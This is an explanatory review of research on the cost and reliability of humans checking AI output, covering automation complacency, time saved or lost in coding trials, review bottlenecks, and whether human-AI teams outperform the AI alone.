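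So far, the evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work is stronger than the evidence that experienced people lose their skills. Weaker learning could still seriously harm checking in the long run, because today's beginners will later review other people's work. Users who lack the skill will miss errors even if they have time, have a good reason to check, and look carefully.

### When is "complacency" just a label?

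*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that calling an operator complacent after an accident explains very little. An investigator may infer from a missed warning that a pilot was complacent, and then give complacency as the reason he missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel call complacency a folk model. They argue that the word replaces one label with another without breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove the explanation wrong, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They would prefer researchers to describe what people do and spend less effort inferring states of mind.

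Moray and Inagaki had raised a related objection in 2000. To show that an operator looked at a gauge too seldom, a researcher has to say how often the operator should have looked. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even an operator who divides his attention perfectly will miss some faults. If faults show on a gauge for ten seconds each, and his other duties make it best to look at that gauge every 40 seconds, he will miss three faults in four. An investigator who examined any one of those misses might well call him complacent.

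*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the calculation that this objection calls for. It works out how often people in a flight simulation should look at each task, one of which is automated, and assigns a penalty to how they actually divided their attention. In data from an earlier experiment, the penalty was higher for people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. This is evidence of a real monitoring failure, although the result depends on how serious the researchers consider a missed fault.

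In this model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is. The officer's best policy did change when the error rate fell from one in forty to one in a hundred, but the two results need not conflict. Her policy changed only because the error rate fell below the break-even point of one in sixty. She should check every figure whether one in twenty or one in forty is wrong, because both rates are above that point.

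A single missed error doesn't show whether a checker is biased or following a reasonable policy. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to set the standard before they see who makes mistakes. For the officer, they could measure the tool's error rate, time her checks and agree with the council on how much harm an error would do. They could then work out which figures she ought to check and see whether she does. If she regularly skips figures worth checking, her policy is poor, whether or not any of them turns out to be wrong.

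They would also have to ask how often she thinks the tool is wrong. If she believes that one figure in a thousand is wrong when the true rate is one in forty, skipping the check is a sensible decision based on a false belief, and telling her the true rate should change it. If she knows the rate and has the time, but still skips checks that are worth the time they take, her behaviour is harder to defend.

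Another test is to change something that shouldn't matter. Researchers could give officers the same figures in polished and in clumsy prose, and tell them truthfully that both versions contain the same number of errors. An officer who still checked the polished version less would be responding to the prose alone. If she hadn't been told, checking it less might be reasonable, since in her experience better writing may have gone with better figures.

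Saving effort doesn't easily explain why the volunteers who opened all the contradicting readings still followed the aid, because they had already done most of the checking. Their choice could still have been reasonable if they had reason to think the aid was more reliable than the readings. The students in Skitka's experiment had no such reason, because they knew that the gauges were accurate.

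## How much work is checking, and who does it?

A tool that errs on a fifth of its tasks can still save time, and one that hardly ever errs can waste it. The result depends on how long the whole job takes, including the checking:

time saved = *H* − (*G* + *C* + *pR*).

Here *H* is the time the task takes by hand, *G* is the time to request and generate the output, *C* is the time to check it, *p* is the chance that it needs rework, and *R* is how long the rework takes.

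Suppose the transport officer needs 60 minutes to write a briefing herself. With an AI system, she takes 5 minutes to generate it and 25 minutes to check it, and there is a 30% chance that she needs another 50 minutes to fix it. Fixing therefore takes 15 minutes on average, so the whole job takes 45 minutes and she saves 15. If the subject is unfamiliar and checking takes 50 minutes, the job takes 70 minutes, 10 more than writing the briefing herself. The two methods take the same time on average when checking takes 40 minutes.

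She may find it hard to tell which case she is in. In the first case, seven briefings out of ten take her 30 minutes and the other three take 80. If she judges the tool by a typical day, she will think it halves her work, when it saves her a quarter.

The formula gives the council's saving only if it includes everybody's time. An officer who forwards the briefing unread spends 5 minutes on a 60-minute task and seems to save 55. If three committee members then spend 25 minutes each working out whether they can rely on the briefing, the council has spent 80 minutes in total and lost 20.

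### Developers who felt faster

Few studies have timed whole jobs. The best-known is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

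The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of 74 tasks. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. If a task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI, about 11 of those 119 minutes went to reviewing and cleaning up. That is substantial, but it can't account for the whole slowdown, especially since developers with AI also spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, though prompting, waiting and idle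 time took up what they saved.

These developers were well placed to check code, but they could also write it quickly, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Expertise reduces both *C* and *H*, so it doesn't guarantee that a tool will save time. The trial timed only the developer who wrote the code, although another developer usually reviewed it. The developers spent about as long on changes after review with AI as without it, which suggests that reviewers weren't receiving much worse work.

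METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time the original developers took by 18% and the time the new ones took by 4%. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so both include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI helps most with such tasks, so the trial probably underestimates the time saved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each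 task had taken. It is therefore considering other designs, such as running short, intensive experiments with better pay, giving developers set tasks, or assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI.

Developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than the first trial found, as METR believes. But the new estimates cover total time, so they don't show whether developers spent less time on checking or on everything else. Agents' code still needed a lot of sorting. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions in which users saved only 44% of the code that agents wrote.

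### When a company doubles its output

The strongest evidence about reviewers comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging adds them to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers.

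The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased submissions by a factor of 1.46, and even that is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

The company had also hired more people, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

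The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 later. At those rates, the number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The typical reviewer also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. They still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading, since logs don't show whether a reviewer found nothing wrong or didn't look.

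So far, there is no sign that quality has suffered. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or errors may be accumulating, because developers undo only the changes they know are faulty. The company could find out by having people examine a random sample of the changes that only software approved.

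The study doesn't report how long anyone spent reviewing. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but much of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue. The company also had generous AI budgets and a lot of new code, which suits AI better than old code. Its gains were therefore probably larger than most firms would see.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked both code changes and software releases among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits, which are saved batches of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types, by 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that work alone.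 Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different sets of tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. The fairer comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a wide gap.

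Review is one plausible reason for the gap. Demirer and colleagues assume in their model that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, but they didn't observe anyone reviewing. Developers also have to test software, decide what to build and judge when it is ready, and one release can contain many more changes than another. The gap shows that something after the writing of code limits output, but not how much of that is checking.

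### How much of the output needs a check?

The officer could reduce her work if she knew which statements were likely to be wrong. Ahuja (2026) estimates in *The Checking Problem* how much this would save in financial firms. The study covers six kinds of document work, including copying terms from fund documents, reconciling accounts and summarising long filings. Four AI models did each task in three ways. In the plain version, the model just answered. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage, state its confidence, and decline if the document didn't support an answer. In the third, it then checked its own work against the source.

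Ahuja defines the review burden as the share of output that a person has to inspect so that no more than 1% of all output remains wrong. The reviewer starts with the tool's lowest-confidence answers and works up to a cut-off.

| What the tool provided | Accuracy | To check, with hindsight | To check, on new cases | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 96.2% | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
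| Answers, sources and confidence | 94.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, with a self-check | 94.8% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

The reviewer had to check everything the plain tool produced because they could not tell doubtful answers from safe ones. Adding citations and stated confidence cut the checking burden to 49%, even though the tool made slightly more errors, because the errors were easier to find.

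How much of the output needs checking could decide whether a tool is worth using. If checking the officer's whole briefing takes 50 minutes, she loses 10 minutes by using AI. If she can safely check only 49% of it, and every statement takes equally long to check, checking takes 24.5 minutes and she saves 15.5.

The two middle columns of the table differ because of when the reviewer chooses the cut-off. Suppose an AI system ranks the forty statements in a bus report by confidence, and the only wrong one is twelfth from the bottom. In hindsight, the officer needed to check only the bottom twelve, or 30%. But she could not have known to stop there, and in the next report the wrong statement may be thirtieth. Ahuja therefore set the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. For the plain tool, the estimate made with hindsight was too low by a factor of 2.7. With citations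 and confidence, the difference was much smaller. With the self-check, it went the other way, which can happen because the cut-offs let too many errors through in four of the twenty tests.

The figure of 100% is partly a product of the method. The plain tool made no errors when copying terms from fund documents, but under this rule a person would still have to check every one. A firm that knew a tool's error rate could check a random sample instead. The plain tool got 3.8% of answers wrong overall, so checking a random 74% would leave about 1% wrong on average, provided the reviewer caught every error in that sample. The second version got 5.2% wrong, so random checking would have to cover 81% to achieve the same result. Stated confidence reduced that to 49%, a smaller improvement than the fall from 100% suggests.

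Ahuja calculated the burden from the models' answers, without human reviewers, and assumed that a person who inspects an error will notice it. The burden counts the answers to be checked, not the minutes spent checking them. It therefore doesn't reflect that doubtful answers may take the longest to check, or that a good citation makes each check quicker.

The officer would probably gain less than these averages suggest, because her reports are more like summaries than forms. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence barely distinguished right statements from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong statement, the right one had the higher confidence only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 7% of the passages the models quoted weren't in the filing.

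### Work for people who never chose the tool

The officer chose to use AI, but her colleagues may only find out when they receive a polished report that doesn't make sense. They have to work out what she meant, check the figures, and either correct the report or have an awkward conversation with her. In 2025 researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University popularised the name "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. About 40% of the 1,150 American office workers they surveyed said they had received some in the past month, and that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with.

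This is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people wrote bad documents before AI existed. They also had to estimate their own time, which developers got badly wrong even right after taking part in METR's study about it. METR (2026) calls surveys of AI users "flawed but useful" for this reason. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells coaching to companies that want their staff to work better.

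Companies that sell measurement software have a similar interest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports figures from one of them, Faros AI, on 22,000 developers. Time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. These figures come from records rather than memory, but the teams weren't a random sample, and their bugs may have had other causes. Literature reviews can also misreport their sources. This one says the original developers' result was essentially unchanged in METR's second trial, but it had gone from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less.

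Open-source maintainers have even less control over what reaches them. They look after free programs, often without pay, and decide which changes from strangers to accept. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that it would stop paying for reports of security flaws after receiving a large number of worthless ones, many of them apparently written with AI. The payments gave people a reason to send reports, and AI let them write one with almost no effort, but a volunteer still had to spend time refuting each one. AI-assisted reports can be useful, though. A few months earlier, Stenberg had praised a batch of real bugs from a researcher who had used AI tools to find them and had sorted the findings before sending them.

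Results from larger datasets are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in their company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests receive no review at all, so maintainers may be protecting their time by ignoring them.

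*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors could account for it, and an average maintainer may treat both kinds much the same.

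Scientific peer review also depends on unpaid work. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) examines ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where submissions have grown quickly. Papers have still received about four reviews each since 2021, but since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. Counting reviews would miss this change, just as counting approvals would have missed the thinner reviews at the software company. AI isn't necessarily the cause, because a fast-growing conference also has to recruit less experienced reviewers.

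Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible paper, like a clear office report, is no longer a sign of effort, but each reader still has to reconstruct its argument before judging it. Reviewers can also shift work to authors by using AI to write their reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. An author who receives such a review may spend an afternoon answering objections that nobody holds.

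### Does writing get cheaper faster than checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In their theory, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The amount people can check then limits how much useful work gets done. They point out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

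The officer's briefing shows why checking becomes the limit on time saved. She would save 20 minutes instead of 15 if generating the briefing took no time, but 27.5 minutes if checking it took half as long.

The model that Demirer and colleagues use gives a more general version of the same limit. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each is of little use without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. Let *θ* be the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1% more material. Even with unlimited material and the same human effort, that stage's output can then grow by a factor of at most

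(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3).

If *θ* is 0.5, the limit is 1.26. Unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by just 26%.

Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They expect firms to use AI for these anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. The officer faced the same incentive when a wrong figure took up half an hour of her time and five hours of the council's. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of skilled checkers as beginners get less practice. Gan predicts a similar shortage, but adds that it would take years to show up and that nobody has tested the prediction.

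The theory is least convincing where a machine can do the checking. Gan's model allows for this. If a share *m* of checking is mechanical, and people have time for a share *k* of the rest, the share of output that gets checked is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*k*.

Suppose a fifth of the checking is mechanical and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the output gets checked. If the output doubles and the number of people stays the same, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40%. If all of the checking is mechanical, that share stays at 100% however much output there is.

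Mathematics comes closest to fully automatic checking. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, although a person still has to make sure that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Software tests come next. Bhati describes a system at Meta that writes tests for existing code and discards any that fail to run, give unreliable results or cover nothing new. In one evaluation, only 25% of the generated tests added coverage. Engineers didn't have to read the discarded tests, and in wider use they accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended.

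Checking can also be quick without being automatic. Finding twelve terms in a long fund document may take an hour, but confirming them takes a few minutes if the tool gives the right page for each. Ma suggests making scientific papers similarly easy to check by including a map of which evidence supports which claim. If an author spent two hours on the map and it saved twenty readers ten minutes each, the readers would save 200 minutes in total for the author's 120. Ma has built a prototype, but the time saving is still unproven.

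Better models also reduce the need for checking. If the officer's system became so accurate that she never had to rework a briefing, she would save another 15 minutes on average, plus the time spent on any checks that were no longer worth making. But she would still have to check a sample of its work to know how accurate it was.

Her own report contains both kinds of work. A program could compare its passenger numbers with the bus company's return every time, with almost no effort. Whether the council should cut a route depends on how much councillors care about the people who use it, so no program can settle that question. As tools take over the mechanical checks, questions like this will make up a larger share of the remaining work.

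Using AI to check AI could help with some of those, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems may share blind spots. In Ahuja's study, when the models checked their own work, the share of their quotations that really appeared in the source rose from 93.3% to 95.2%, but their answers were no more accurate. The study's automatic checks also missed an error in the answer key. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

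## Do a person and an AI together do better than either alone?

People who use AI usually do better than people who work without it. On average, though, a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two does alone. Both findings can come from the same experiment because the comparisons are different.

### Two standards

Suppose the transport officer gets 70 out of 100 briefings right when she works alone, and her AI system gets 85 right. She checks everything the system writes and corrects 40% of its errors, which is 6 of the 15 wrong briefings. If she also wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers, she spoils 4.25 briefings on average, and 86.75 end up right. If she wrongly overrides 10%, she spoils 8.5, and 82.5 end up right.

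Both results beat the officer's own 70, but only 86.75 beats the AI's 85. Researchers call a team's result *augmentation* when it beats the unaided person's, and *synergy* when it beats the better of the person's and the AI's. A council that compared 82.5 with the officer's old record would see a gain of 12.5 points, but it would have gained 15 by forwarding the AI's briefings unread.

Synergy is hard to reach because, as in any review, the officer has to correct more answers than she spoils. Here that means leaving about 93% of the AI's right answers alone. If her mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 95.5% of briefings, so in principle there is plenty of room for improvement. But she could reach that figure only by always knowing which of them to believe.

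The standard that matters depends on the options available. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with AI than without it. If the hospital could also leave the diagnosis to the AI alone, it needs to know whether a doctor and an AI together do better than either alone.

### What the syntheses find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper expresses these on one scale, Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

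| Experiments | Team compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | Better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better of the two | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | Better of the two | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | Better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

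In a decision task people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. Only three of the experiments divided the work between them in advance.

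The biggest factor was whether the person or the AI was better alone. One set of experiments used the same design and pool of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

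The baseline is slightly too strict. The higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck, so a team exactly as good as its better member would look a little worse. The overall loss was also less clear in later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found neither an overall loss nor an overall gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat the unaided person (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the rest could not show whether the team did better than the AI would have by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of just 30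 papers at each stage. A gross error is less likely because the result closely agrees with the 2024 one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

Medical reviews suggest the same, but less precisely. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reposts the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which teams rarely achieved full synergy and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible studies of language models. They based their estimate for diagnostic accuracy on two of those studies, and its confidence interval ran from a 92% reduction to a 33-fold increase.

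In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object that these experiments seldom let people learn when to trust the AI. They re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and only ten told any participants whether their answers had been right. Synergy averaged 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference was uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

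The objection is a good reason not to assume that the average loss applies in every case. It is less useful to an employer, because an officer who writes briefings gets about as little feedback as the people in those experiments.

### Doctors and a model that scores higher

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

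All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used the model, so the doctors had not simply failed to open it. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. According to Sánchez, the trial tested none of these explanations.

The comparison is also uneven. Goh and colleagues refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own. Clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings, so the "model alone" still depended on their work. The scoring gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes at length. It is unclear how much of the content behind the model's 92% score the doctors saw.

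Doctors can benefit from GPT-4 despite the null result in one trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that began the same month at the same three institutions, 92 doctors decided what to do for a patient rather than what was wrong. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Beginners can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without.

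Newer models make it harder for a person and an AI together to match the AI alone. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on 40 rare bone or joint diseases. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 90% right. They then showed one of these models' answers to 42 orthopaedic doctors who had already diagnosed the same cases alone. Senior doctors' accuracy rose from 59% to 83%, and that of doctors with intermediate experience rose from 42% to 69%.

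These doctors did see the model's answers, so their scores can be used to calculate the minimum number of right answers they rejected. The model was right on 90 cases in a hundred, and the senior doctors ended up right on 83.3, so they must have rejected at least 6.7 of its 90 right answers, or 7%. For the intermediate group the minimum is 21.2 out of 90, or 24%. Both figures would be higher if the doctors corrected any of the model's errors. They had some excuse for rejecting right answers, because the researchers had warned them that the model might be wrong and did not let them look anything up. Some of the improvement may also have come from a second attempt, since every doctor saw the cases again on the same day.

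In one randomised simulation, doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with an AI assistant than without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients in April and May 2025. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After adjustment, their submissions included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

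The assistant helped the doctors, at least compared with having no reference sources. It is unclear whether the doctors improved on the assistant. Doctors using it did about as well as the assistant alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, but the researchers published their data, and the judges of the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it.

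The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to do harm with the easiest. This pattern may be misleading, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant had got wrong. If those doctors got some cases wrong through bad luck, other doctors would have done better on the same cases with or without the assistant.

### When the AI can't do the task, or the user can't describe it

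In a 2023 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked on 18 ordinary tasks, such as coming up with a new shoe and planning how to sell it. Compared with consultants without GPT-4, those who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and received much higher ratings from graders.

The researchers had also designed one problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they read it alongside the interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of the model's competence a jagged frontier, because two tasks that look equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides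 of it.

A current model may well solve the brand problem. Users will still face the same difficulty as long as models fail at some tasks like it, because the consultants could not tell from the problem itself that it was beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably. A firm that tested GPT-4 only on the 18 ordinary tasks would have had no warning either.

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the British public read a medical scenario and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group.

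Some information was lost because users left out details that the models needed. More was lost because the models often mentioned a relevant condition among several suggestions, and users didn't reliably pick it. Neither problem has much to do with the models' medical knowledge, so a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily remove them, but one that asked better questions and gave fewer suggestions might.

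### Over-relying and under-relying on the same tool

The doctors who turned down correct diagnoses were under-relying on the model. Researchers call this tendency *algorithm aversion*, a term from 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform people. They forgave human mistakes more easily than the model's.

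Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. After estimating a quantity, people moved further towards advice they believed came from an algorithm than towards advice they believed came from other people. The exception was professionals who regularly made forecasts. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

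The findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. People in the 2019 experiments had mostly not seen the algorithm fail, and were comparing it with strangers. Those in the 2015 experiments had seen it fail, and were comparing it with their own judgement. The transport officer may therefore accept too much from a new system in her first month, and too little after one of its mistakes embarrasses her. She may also do both on the same afternoon, accepting too many of its figures on housing, which she knows little about, and too few on buses, where she trusts her own instincts.

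Even an officer who trusts the AI about the right amount overall can override right answers and accept wrong ones. In the example where she wrongly overrides 10% of the right answers, she changes 14.5 briefings in a hundred, close to the 15 that the AI gets wrong. But only six of the briefings she changes were wrong, and she lets nine other wrong ones through. Telling her to trust the system more would save some of the right answers but let more errors through, so she needs a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

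In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a 2019 AI model. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists but did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings, and treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image.

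These two mistakes can push in opposite directions. Suppose there is a 50% chance of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading gives odds of 4 to 1 against disease, and the AI's gives 9 to 1 in favour. If their evidence is independent, she should multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 4 in favour, or a probability of 69%. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she treats its odds as 3 to 1, arrives at 43% and wrongly leans towards no disease.

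Suppose she and the AI each put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if both noticed only the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information, and the probability is still 80%. She gives the AI's estimate too little weight when it disagrees with hers and too much when it agrees, so its agreement reassures her most when they share an error.

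Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, measured how often medical professionals accepted wrong AI advice and how often they rejected correct advice. More than 300 participants diagnosed a case, saw a simulated AI's opinion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time. When it disagreed with them, they kept their own diagnosis in 72% of cases. Those whose first diagnosis was right seldom switched to the AI's wrong one, but those whose first diagnosis was wrong kept it more often than they adopted the AI's correct one.

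In these studies, then, relying too little on the AI did more harm than relying on it too much, though studies of wrong advice might suggest the opposite. The procedure probably contributed, since participants committed to a diagnosis first. Keeping their own view in 72% of disagreements was not always a mistake, because in two of the six studies the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

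### Should the person step aside?

If people add nothing to a more accurate AI, an employer could let it work alone. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this conclusion for radiology. They calculated that, unless radiologists learn to use the AI's predictions better, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. In the example with 82.5% accuracy, removing the officer would give the council 2.5 more correct briefings per hundred and save the time she spends checking.

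This counts every error as equally bad. Suppose that each of the six errors she corrects would have wasted five hours of the council's time, and each of the 8.5 she introduces wastes half an hour. She then saves the council 30 hours and wastes about four, even though she makes the work less accurate. Few of the experiments weighted errors by the harm they would do.

Rare errors are also hard to find in a trial. If an AI system makes no mistakes in a hundred trial briefings, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A disastrous error that occurs once in a thousand briefings would probably not appear in the trial. A council might therefore remove its checker because of a trial that was unlikely to reveal the errors she was there to catch.

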